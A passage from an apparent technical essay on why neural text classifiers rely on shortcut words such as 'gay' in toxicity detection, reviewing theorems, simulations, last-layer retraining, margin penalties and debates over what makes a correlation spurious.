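- The shortcut then grows exponentially, because a larger outgoing weight increases the push on the shortcut weight and the reverse. This growth is proportional to ½ − λ, so 1% of counterexamples hardly slows it. The combination grows exponentially too, but from a start that is smaller by a factor of about √d. A neuron gets a push towards the combination only if its random starting weights already lean that way. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the shortcut almost everywhere.
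- The last phase takes up most of the training. Examples that fit the shortcut now have a margin of about γ and counterexamples have a margin of about −γ. As γ rises, the shortcut grows more slowly, and a factor of e^−γ suppresses the growth of the combination. At γ = 4 this factor is 0.018.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples as d grows. This holds even after the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn the combination if there were no shortcut. The theorem describes the network only at that point in training, so the network may still learn the combination later.

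The theorem also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so no fixed share of counterexamples, however small, satisfies this condition as d grows. Only the last phase depends on this condition. With a fixed share, the shortcut eventually reaches the balance described above, where the counterexamples weaken it as much as the other examples strengthen it, and the suppression stops increasing. The earlier phases proceed as before with any fixed share below one half, so even a network that eventually learns the combination relies on the shortcut first.

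For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar worked out what happens in an idealised model of a single neuron. Suppose the shortcut has reached its balance, at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ). An ordinary example then has an error of λ and a counterexample has an error of 1 − λ. Weighted by how common they are, each group contributes λ(1 − λ). The two contributions cancel for the shortcut, but for the combination they add up, because it predicts the label correctly in both groups. Multiplying the sum by the square of the outgoing weight, which in this model equals the shortcut's margin, gives

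growth rate of the combination = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The table also shows how long the combination would take to overtake the shortcut if its weight started at 0.001 and the learning rate were 0.05, the value in most of the simulations.

| Share of counterexamples | Shortcut's margin at balance | Growth rate | Steps to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | about 1,700 |
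| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | about 11,400 |

In this model, the shortcut delays learning the contextual distinction but does not prevent it. Reducing the counterexamples by a factor of 100 makes learning about 30 times slower. A developer who stops training early would not be able to tell this delay from a complete failure to learn the distinction.

The formula is useful only for small shares. It peaks at a share of about 18% and falls to zero at one half, where the shortcut carries no information, but networks do learn XOR in that case. The formula goes wrong because the idealised neuron's outgoing weight depends on the shortcut and falls to zero when the shortcut carries no information.

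The only results for a whole network with a fixed share of counterexamples come from simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with 100 inputs and 10 neurons. With enough counterexamples, the shortcut's weight first rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the combination around step 500. The network ended up with two separate groups of neurons, one responding to the combination and the other to the shortcut. It could classify both kinds of example perfectly but never fully lost the shortcut. This separation may explain why last-layer retraining works, since retraining changes only how much each existing feature counts.

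The analysis covers only two-layer models whose inputs have two possible values, with one shortcut competing against one correct rule. Real text has many shortcuts, and the context needed to classify it correctly is rarely a single pair of words.

### When a strong shortcut helps

Large errors on counterexamples might even help a network learn the harder rule. Chou and Hoang (2026) tested this in *When Data Imbalance Helps* with small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each input was five whole numbers, and the label depended on whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

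Each model was trained 30 times on 16,384 sequences, each time from a different random starting point. A run counted as a success if, in at least one check during training, the model correctly classified all 2,048 test sequences, in which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. The table compares two models. One has a single layer with one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the sequence. The other has two layers with two heads each.

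| Shortcut correct in training | Successes, one layer | Successes, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer model did worse as the shortcut became more reliable, but the two-layer model did much better. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, counterexamples produced about 9 times as much gradient as the other examples in the one-layer model and about 17 times as much in the two-layer model. In the one-layer model, the two groups of examples pushed the weights in almost exactly opposite directions until the end of training. This opposition mostly faded in the successful two-layer runs. Chou and Hoang think the strong push from the counterexamples reorganised the two-layer model, but they present this as a correlation and haven't yet tested it by intervening.

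These results are good evidence against the idea that a dominant shortcut always prevents a network from learning anything else. It is less clear how far they apply to text classifiers. A shortcut that is right 50% of the time carries no information, so the two-layer model must have failed at that setting for another reason, perhaps because it memorised the training sequences. The shortcut was never right more than 90% of the time in these experiments, so they don't cover very rare counterexamples. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer runs reached full accuracy at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

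### Fitting the counterexamples through noise

A network can also reduce its errors on counterexamples by memorising them. Puli and colleagues showed this with a linear model that receives the core feature directly as an input, so it doesn't need to combine other inputs to compute it. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 features each. The core feature always equals the label, which is coded as 1 or −1. The shortcut's sign matches the label 90% of the time, and its values are ten times as large, which makes it faster to learn. The other 298 features are random noise.

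The core feature alone would classify every example correctly. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model had 100% accuracy on the training set but less than 40% on a test set in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was about 90% on new examples that fitted the shortcut and about 30% on new counterexamples. The training loss was around a billionth, so the model had not got stuck partway through training.

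The model had fitted the roughly 100 counterexamples in the training set through their noise. To construct such a fit, Puli and colleagues' proof multiplies each counterexample's noise values by its label, adds up the results over all the counterexamples, and uses a small multiple of the sum as the weights on the noise features. These weights therefore include a copy of each counterexample's own noise values. When the model scores one of these counterexamples, multiplying its noise values by that copy gives a sum of 298 squares, each averaging 1, so the margin rises by about 298 times the small multiple.

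For an example that fits the shortcut, the same weights multiply unrelated random numbers. The sum of these products averages zero, with a typical size of √(298 × 100), or about 173. The benefit to counterexamples grows in proportion to the number of noise features, but the disturbance to other examples grows only with its square root. With enough noise features, the model can therefore correct all the training counterexamples without misclassifying the rest. A new counterexample has different noise, so it gets no correction and the shortcut decides its label.

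Text contains many rare details that a network could memorise in this way, such as an unusual name, a misspelling or the title of an obscure article. If a harmless comment contains both "gay" and such a title, the network could fit it by learning to associate the title with harmless comments. This would remove the error on that comment without teaching the network when "gay" is harmless.

### Why gradient descent settles on this solution

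Puli and colleagues trace this preference to how training continues after the model classifies every example correctly. The loss keeps falling as the margins grow, and in a linear model the weights gradually approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score. If the shortcut's values are ten times the core feature's, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but its square is 0.01 instead of 1. The model then also needs some weight on noise features to correct the counterexamples. If there are few counterexamples and many noise features, the sum of squared weights can still be lower than if the model used the core feature.

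They prove that the max-margin solution almost certainly relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if fewer than one in ten training examples are counterexamples, the dataset is large enough, there are enough noise features, and the shortcut's values are large enough. Under these conditions, accuracy on new counterexamples is no better than chance. The number of noise features needed grows with the number of counterexamples, and the theorem leaves some constants unspecified, so we can't use it to determine exactly when a given dataset will cause this problem.

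The experiment had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so the result doesn't depend on having more weights than examples, which is a common explanation for memorisation. Puli and colleagues found the same reliance on the shortcut when they penalised large weights and when they trained neural networks on the task.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compared training with and without noise features in a similar setup, where the shortcut was again right 90% of the time. Both models learned the shortcut first. Without noise features, the model could fit the counterexamples only by relying more on the core feature, and it eventually classified new examples correctly. With noise features, the model memorised the counterexamples and kept using the shortcut. The share of counterexamples was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the opportunity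 to memorise.

This also explains why ten counterexamples were enough in the toy case. The model had only two features to use, the word and the hostility, whereas real comments have thousands.

### Keeping the margins equal

If large and unequal margins cause the problem, training could aim for equal ones. Puli and colleagues proved that a linear model with more training examples than features must rely on the core feature alone if it gives every example exactly the same margin. This is because only the core feature adds the same amount to every margin. The shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, and the noise changes each one by a different amount.

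They tested four loss functions that discourage very large margins. One is the standard loss up to a chosen margin, after which it rises again. Another adds a penalty on the squared score, an idea that Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed as a cure for gradient starvation under the name spectral decoupling:

loss = cross-entropy + (c/2) × score²

With c = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. Training raises margins below that value and lowers those above it, so the model can't keep reducing the loss on easy examples by becoming more confident in the shortcut.

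Puli and colleagues tried these losses on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity and for eight kinds of identity mention. Combining the two toxicity labels with the eight identities gives 16 groups, and the researchers measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. One comparison method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The researchers chose each method's settings either with or without information about which identities the validation comments mention.

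| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, identities known | Worst-group accuracy, identities unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Squared-score penalty | 69.9% | 67.8% |

The penalty did as well as the more demanding method when the identities were known and much better when they weren't. This matters because developers often don't know which words to check. However, these results are averages of only two runs per method, and even the best model misclassified about 30% of the examples in its worst group.

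The size of the gain is also uncertain, because results with the standard loss vary a lot. Bayat and colleagues reported 69.5% with it on CivilComments, about the same as Puli and colleagues' best result with a modified loss. The two teams may have defined the groups differently. But Puli and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate and the weight penalty could move the standard loss's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on a dataset of celebrity photographs. They suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing, much as their modified losses do.

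Bayat and colleagues proposed a remedy for memorisation. They train two networks on different halves of the data, and each predicts labels for the half it hasn't seen. If the prediction for an example is wrong, a model could probably fit that example only by memorising it, so the final training gives it more influence. When they used group information to choose settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.5% to 74.0% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 74.6% on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. Without group information, the gain on CivilComments shrank to about one percentage point, but most of the gain on MultiNLI remained.

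Researchers disagree about why the squared-score penalty works. Pezeshki and colleagues derived it from their theory of starvation, which holds that the penalty stops a strong feature from interfering with the learning of a weaker one. Puli and colleagues showed that the penalty works in a linear example where a key assumption of this theory fails. Their own explanation, based on equal margins, accounts for that result, so it is better supported for linear models. Neither theory covers large text classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

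The penalty also doesn't remove the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with a colour that matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with the standard loss and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on images without colour. But when the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks followed it equally often, though the penalised one was less confident. The experiment shows that the penalty can work, but because they used the test images to choose the settings, it doesn't show how well the penalty would work on an unknown shortcut.

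### How rare the counterexamples have to be

Defenders of the data explanation can reply that these results still depend on a shortage of counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires their share to shrink towards zero, and Puli and colleagues' theorem requires it to be below 10%. The cats-and-dogs data had none. In Chou and Hoang's experiments, 10% was enough for most of the two-layer runs to succeed. On this reading, the work on gradient descent mainly explains how a shortage leads a classifier to rely on the easy cue. It adds that when counterexamples are few, the network can memorise them instead of learning a general rule from their error signal.

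The reply is persuasive for the theorems but fits the original case less well. About 42% of the Talk page comments containing "gay" were harmless, so counterexamples were far from rare. To apply the theorems there, one would have to argue that the relevant counterexamples were the short self-descriptions, whose number is unknown.

Rarity also isn't the only thing that matters, because a strong enough shortcut can outweigh many counterexamples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for a linear model with two features. The model favours the shortcut if

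shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > core feature strength

where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut is right and strength is the size of a feature's values. If the shortcut is 1.25 times as strong as the core feature, counterexamples have to make up less than 10% of the data for this to hold. If it is twice as strong, the limit is 25%, and if it is ten times as strong, the limit is 45%. A theorem by Bayat and colleagues goes further. It requires the shortcut to be right in only slightly more than half of the examples, provided that it is strong enough and the model can memorise the rest.

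A single word is probably a strong feature in this sense, since it looks much the same wherever it occurs, while hostility can take many forms. If so, balancing the labels for a word removes its advantage only when the balance is nearly exact. Puli and colleagues point out that balancing by giving existing counterexamples more weight leaves the max-margin solution unchanged, because a model that has memorised them already fits them. New counterexamples have different noise, so each one gives the model more to memorise.

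## Third view: the model represents context but its output ignores it

A network may have learned to tell hostile uses of a word from harmless ones and still give the wrong label. Its last layer adds up weighted features to get the score, as logistic regression does, so a large weight on the word's presence can outweigh a feature that correctly represents whether the sentence is hostile. The first version of Perspective behaved this way in Borkan and colleagues' template tests, where it could tell hostile from harmless sentences containing "gay" but scored both too high.

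If only the last layer's weights are at fault, changing them should repair the classifier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a method that they call deep feature reweighting and others call last-layer retraining:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the lopsided training set.
2. Sort some held-out texts into groups by label and by whether they contain the shortcut. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number of random texts from each of the others.
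3. Freeze the network and discard its last layer. Run the balanced texts through the rest and record the numbers that used to feed the last layer. For BERT there are 768 per text.
4. Fit a new last layer to these numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random texts and average the weights.

The measure is again worst-group accuracy. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. The three labels, each with and without negation, make six groups. In CivilComments, the shortcut is the mention of an identity. Kirichenko and colleagues used the 16 groups described earlier, while *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) merged the identities,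 which leaves four groups. Both studies used BERT. The table also shows Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups with the highest loss.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, 16 groups (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments, 4 groups (Izmailov and colleagues) | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
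| MultiNLI (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI (Izmailov and colleagues) | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% |

Retraining only the last layer, which has at most about 2,300 weights here, does nearly as well as training the whole network to improve accuracy on the group it classifies worst.

The gain on CivilComments is little evidence of improvement on harmless comments like "I am a gay man", though. In the four-group version, harmless comments that mention an identity make up a third of the data. If Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary classifier had got 39% of them wrong, its overall error rate would have been at least 13%, but it was only about 8%. The errors in the worst group must therefore be toxic comments that the model missed. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, compared with half of the balanced set, so refitting makes the model more likely to call any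 comment toxic. Average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2% in the 16-group version. Since most comments are harmless, the refitted classifier probably flagged more harmless comments than before.

Another result from Izmailov and colleagues supports this reading. They gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight during ordinary training, ignored identities, and stopped when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. Worst-group accuracy reached 78.9%, the same as with refitting the last layer. MultiNLI is a cleaner test because its three labels are about equally common. Average accuracy there fell only from 82.8% to 82.1%, so the gain of five to nine points in worst-group accuracy probably comes from relying less on negation words.

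### What a successful refit shows

The refitted layer is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to find out what information they contain. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of those values can recover the label. The network may not have used that information before the refit, or even learned it in training.

A linear probe can score highly even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) gave an untrained network inputs that depended on two hidden quantities. With about 100 units, a probe could recover both almost perfectly. They then tested the reverse direction and found that the two quantities explained about 20% of the variation in the internal values of a wide untrained network, compared with 99% for a network trained to report the quantities under a strong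 weight penalty. A high probe score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in a control experiment. They trained a network on images of the digits 0 and 1, then refitted its last layer to tell coats from dresses in images that showed a digit above the garment. The refitted network scored 92.1%, though its original training images contained no garments.

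A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). In text, a probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. To check for this, researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe learns those labels just as well (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

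To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and watch the output. Newer language models can represent a feature without using it much. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout often recovered a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B reasonably well, but editing the directions found by the readout had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. In two smaller Llama models, both the readout and the edits worked relatively well.

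### The balanced set contains counterexamples

Last-layer retraining also can't show that counterexamples are unnecessary, because the balanced set contains them. In MultiNLI, counterexamples are pairs with a negation word that are not contradictions. The training set has 3,513 of them, or 1.7% of all pairs. The smallest validation group has 613 pairs, so each refit uses about 1,226 counterexamples. The new layer is therefore trained on fewer counterexamples than the original network was, but they make up a third of its data.

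*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this balance matters by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the training set and the held-out set. Last-layer retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When both sets kept MultiNLI's original imbalance, ordinary training did better than every version of it.

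They also found that refitting the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on equally balanced data, with an especially close match on CivilComments. This supports part of both explanations. Better-balanced data seem to add little to the features the network learns, but the last layer needs that balance to weight them properly.

Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the counterexamples from the CivilComments training data, leaving only toxic comments that mentioned an identity and harmless ones that didn't. A network trained on these comments had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%, and refitting its last layer on a balanced set raised this to 66.5%. So a network can contain usable information about toxicity even if the shortcut alone was enough to fit its training data. However, part of that information may have come from BERT's pretraining, and refitting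 the last layer still required counterexamples.

### Never learned, or learned and outvoted?

One way to separate these possibilities is to apply the same refit to the network before and after fine-tuning, as Izmailov and colleagues did with BERT on MultiNLI. If BERT had learned nothing about the core feature during fine-tuning, the two scores should have been about the same. After refitting, worst-group accuracy was 37.4% without fine-tuning, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, and 73.8% with it. The balanced pairs were the same in both cases, so they can't account for the difference. Fine-tuning on lopsided data had made the relation between the sentences much easier to read out. Pretraining mattered too, because a network of the same design that started from random weights reached only 45.4% after training and refitting.

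The same comparison gives a different result for Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 88.2% after a refit without any fine-tuning on Waterbirds, and fine-tuning raised this only to 92.9%. A successful refit on Waterbirds therefore mostly shows what the network learned in pretraining.

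Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, turned the question into a sum. It compares a network trained on lopsided data, one trained on clean data, and one that combines the lopsided network's features with a last layer trained on clean data:

error(lopsided) − error(clean) = [error(lopsided) − error(combined)] + [error(combined) − error(clean)]

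The first bracket is the damage that a better last layer can undo, as we'd expect if the core feature was outweighed. The second is the damage that remains because the features are worse. For a rough estimate on MultiNLI, we can use Group DRO in place of the clean network. Refitting the last layer then recovers 8.8 of 11.8 points in Kirichenko and colleagues' results, and 5.1 of 6.0 in Izmailov and colleagues'. This probably overstates the last layer's share of the damage, since Group DRO also trains on the lopsided data and may miss some of the same features.

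Tsoy and Konstantinov applied their method to image classifiers and divided each network into six blocks of layers. No single block accounted for all the damage, so at least for images, the fault isn't confined to the last layer. Early layers mainly made the shortcut easier to use, while later ones mainly lost information about the core feature.

A stronger test is to block the shortcut inside the network without supplying new labels. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the reviews, but each always appeared with the same label. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the reviews contained the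 "negative" actor's name.

To find where the name took effect, they replaced parts of the network's internal activity with values recorded when the same review contained a neutral name. Most of the direct effect on the label came from a few attention heads in late layers, which responded to the name itself and pushed the output towards a label. Copying this pathway's activity from the run with the shortcut name into the neutral run reproduced 11 of the 19.5 percentage points of accuracy lost on positive reviews.

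Switching off the heads that responded to the shortcut greatly reduced its effect and hardly changed the rest of the model's behaviour. This used no counterexamples, so the better predictions must have come from what the network already computed from the rest of the review. This is the most direct evidence here that the model learned context but the shortcut outweighed it. However, the shortcut was artificial, the researchers knew which names to look for, and the pathway explained only a little over half of the effect. The effects of an actor's name and a review's tone also simply add up, so the experiment doesn't cover combinations like "not bad".

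### Where refitting the last layer fails

Refitting works less well with examples that the network has already trained on. On CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues got 58.0% with a balanced subset of the training data, compared with 70.1% with new comments. The network trained without counterexamples reached 66.5%. Its balanced set also came from the training data, but it had not seen the counterexamples in that set before. On MultiNLI the gap was smaller, 71.5% against 73.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues think a network represents counterexamples from its training set differently from new ones. Memorising the training examples would have this effect.

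The method also fails when the network has not learned the core feature. In one image experiment, each picture combined a digit with a car or a truck, and the digit always predicted the label. Refitting this network did no better than refitting one trained on the digits alone, which scored 61.4%.

A network that represents both features may not do so in separate neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated network used separate groups of neurons, and *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining helps by lowering the weights on the shortcut neurons relative to the others. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied a skin cancer classifier. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. They found, however, that some neurons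 responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only raise or lower the weight on the whole neuron, so it cannot reduce the patch's influence through that neuron without also reducing the lesion's.

After refitting, accuracy on malignant images without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign images without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. The refitted model still responded to the patch in some images. A text classifier would have the same problem if its features mixed "contains the word" with "is hostile".

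Fine-tuning can even make the features worse. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature predicts the label with much less noise than the shortcut does. If the core feature is noisier, the fine-tuned network can end up with less useful features than the pretrained one had, and a new last layer can't restore what was lost. This could happen with toxicity data, because raters can disagree about whether a comment is hostile but not about whether it contains a particular word.

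## Fourth view: the association is often legitimate evidence

About 58% of the Talk page comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. If we knew only that one of these comments contained the word, 58% would be the right estimate of the chance that it was toxic. So the association isn't obviously a mistake.

### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other and the correlation arose by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The correlation is spurious because the phase of the moon drives both, but it is also stable, so you could use it to predict the tide.

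Machine learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in this causal sense. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it didn't hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was socially harmful (80), or wasn't one a human would use (53). Many papers combined several of these reasons.

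In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) distinguish three uses of "spurious correlation" for language data. Some researchers mean a correlation that exists for no good reason, like the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. Others mean one that fails to generalise. The strictest use, which Gardner and colleagues adopt in their work on competency problems, covers every correlation between a single word and a label. "Amazing" correlates with praise for an obvious reason, so the correlation is genuine by the first definition but spurious by the last.

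People agree more easily about particular words. Wang and Culotta called a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. Two annotators applied this test to words with large weights in four classifiers, and their raw agreement was about 96%.

| Dataset | Genuine | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 174 | 90 |
| Kindle book reviews | 100 | 119 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 73 | 40 |
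| Toxic tweets | 45 | 72 |

Annotators judged almost half of these heavily weighted words to be spurious. Yet using them was justified, at least on texts like those in the training set. When Wang and Culotta removed the spurious words from the film review classifier, its AUC rose by up to 20% on sentences where those words favoured the wrong label, but fell by about 20% on sentences where they favoured the right one. Overall performance declined because the second group was larger.

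### Pizza, "delicious" and "wasn't"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a tiny grammar for restaurant reviews to distinguish whether a word predicts the label from whether changing it would change the label. Each review consists of a dish, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't delicious". Only the verb and the adjective determine whether the review is positive.

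The grammar first picks a dish and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is zero, reviewers like both dishes equally. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α is 0.6. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any of these reviews would not change its label, a property called counterfactual invariance. "Pizza" therefore helps predict the label without affecting it, and a classifier that relies on the word will do badly on reviews by people who dislike pizza.

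The grammar then picks the wording. A positive review contains "was delicious" with probability β₊, and otherwise "wasn't disappointing". A negative review contains "was disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise "wasn't delicious". Half of all reviews are positive, so it follows that

share of reviews with "delicious" that are positive = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

share of reviews with "wasn't" that are positive = (1 − β₊) / (2 − β₊ − β₋)

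"Wasn't" gives no information about the label if happy and unhappy reviewers use negation equally often (β₊ = β₋). "Delicious" gives none if unhappy reviewers write "wasn't delicious" as often as happy ones write "was delicious" (β₊ = 1 − β₋). Both conditions hold only if β₊ and β₋ are both one half.

| β₊ | β₋ | Positive share with "delicious" | Positive share with "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 83% | 20% |
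| 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, neither word predicts the label on its own, but adding or removing the negation flips every label, and so does swapping the adjective. This is the same problem as the four snippets with "good", "bad" and "not", from which logistic regression learned nothing.

Real reviewers don't negate half of their sentences, and a larger grammar would add more conditions like this. Eisenstein therefore expects texts in which no single word is informative to be extremely rare, even when they are carefully collected and labelled. I find no good answer to this in the arguments for the strictest definition.

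"Delicious" correlates with praise because of its meaning and because people usually don't negate it, and neither reason is a flaw in the data.

But this argument defends "delicious", and "gay" is a different sort of word. Replacing "gay" with almost any other group would leave "I hate all gay people" toxic and "I am a gay man" harmless. In sentences like these, "gay", like "pizza", doesn't help determine the label, though it does in certain other uses, such as the schoolyard insult. Anyone defending its association with toxicity therefore mostly has to defend the word as a clue that happens to be useful.

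### Words that a good reader needs

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word with another fitting word would change a text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would give it the first text's label. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity because deleting it often changes the meaning of a sentence, so even a perfect reader has to use words like it. It scores low on sufficiency because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

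This distinction matters for balancing. Joshi and colleagues compared two features of MNLI's sentence pairs. One was a pair of exclamation marks they had added, which is irrelevant to the label. The other was a large vocabulary overlap between the two sentences, which they count as necessary because changing a shared word often changes the label. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa (a pretrained model similar to BERT) on examples from one group, and tested it on the other.

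For the exclamation marks, accuracy was similar in both groups. For overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge. To see that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" implies that he stays in a cold place, a model has to know that northern Canada is cold. One group may be harder than the other, so a gap in accuracy between texts with and without a feature is weak evidence that the model relies on that feature.

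### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't remove every misleading correlation without also removing what the model should learn. Their first example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced by word. A model can still get every phrase right by memorising the word pairs. It may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good", which contains no pair.

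The obvious next step is to balance pairs of words as well. To show where this leads, they use the XOR function:

| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples are balanced for each single digit, and a model can learn the function from them. To balance the pairs, we have to add a copy of every input with the opposite label. Each input then appears equally often with both labels, so a model can no longer learn the function from the examples.

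Adding longer texts can balance a shorter phrase without mislabelling anything, as "not very good" is a correctly labelled counterexample to "very good". But if we balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, no signal would remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can improve generalisation by removing some misleading correlations, but they leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

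In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) weighted each training example so that the labels would be as balanced as possible for thousands of words at once. This worked for three datasets: SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). The table shows how far the label shares were from balance on average, for single words and for a random sample of 200 two-word sequences.

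| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before and after | Word pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

Reweighting the data made single words more balanced but pairs of words less balanced. On SNLI and QQP, models trained on the reweighted data were still significantly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than with another. The evidence of bias was weaker than before, but the tests measure how sure we can be that a bias exists, not its size. Networks that Serrano and colleagues trained from scratch were also biased, so pretraining can't be the only cause.

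The word "nobody" illustrates one limit of reweighting. In SNLI's training set, it occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. Giving the three labels equal weight for this word alone would mean counting each of the 13, on average, about 364 times as much as a contradiction. A network could fit these heavily weighted examples by memorising the 13 sentence pairs.

### Default meanings

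Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether complete balance is desirable. Writers leave out most of what readers need to know, so readers fill the gaps with whatever is most likely. In 2022, a sensible reader asked to name the president of the United States would have answered Joe Biden, but Donald Trump if the question was about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*. A model that had seen every answer equally often would have no default. It would also lack common-sense defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

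A toxicity classifier also meets texts with too little context, such as a comment that consists of the single word "gay". For these, the 58% is a reasonable starting point. But the complaint about "I am a gay man" concerns a sentence whose context is plain, and there a default should give way. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of toxicity given word and context = odds given the word × (frequency of the context in toxic comments with the word ÷ its frequency in harmless ones)

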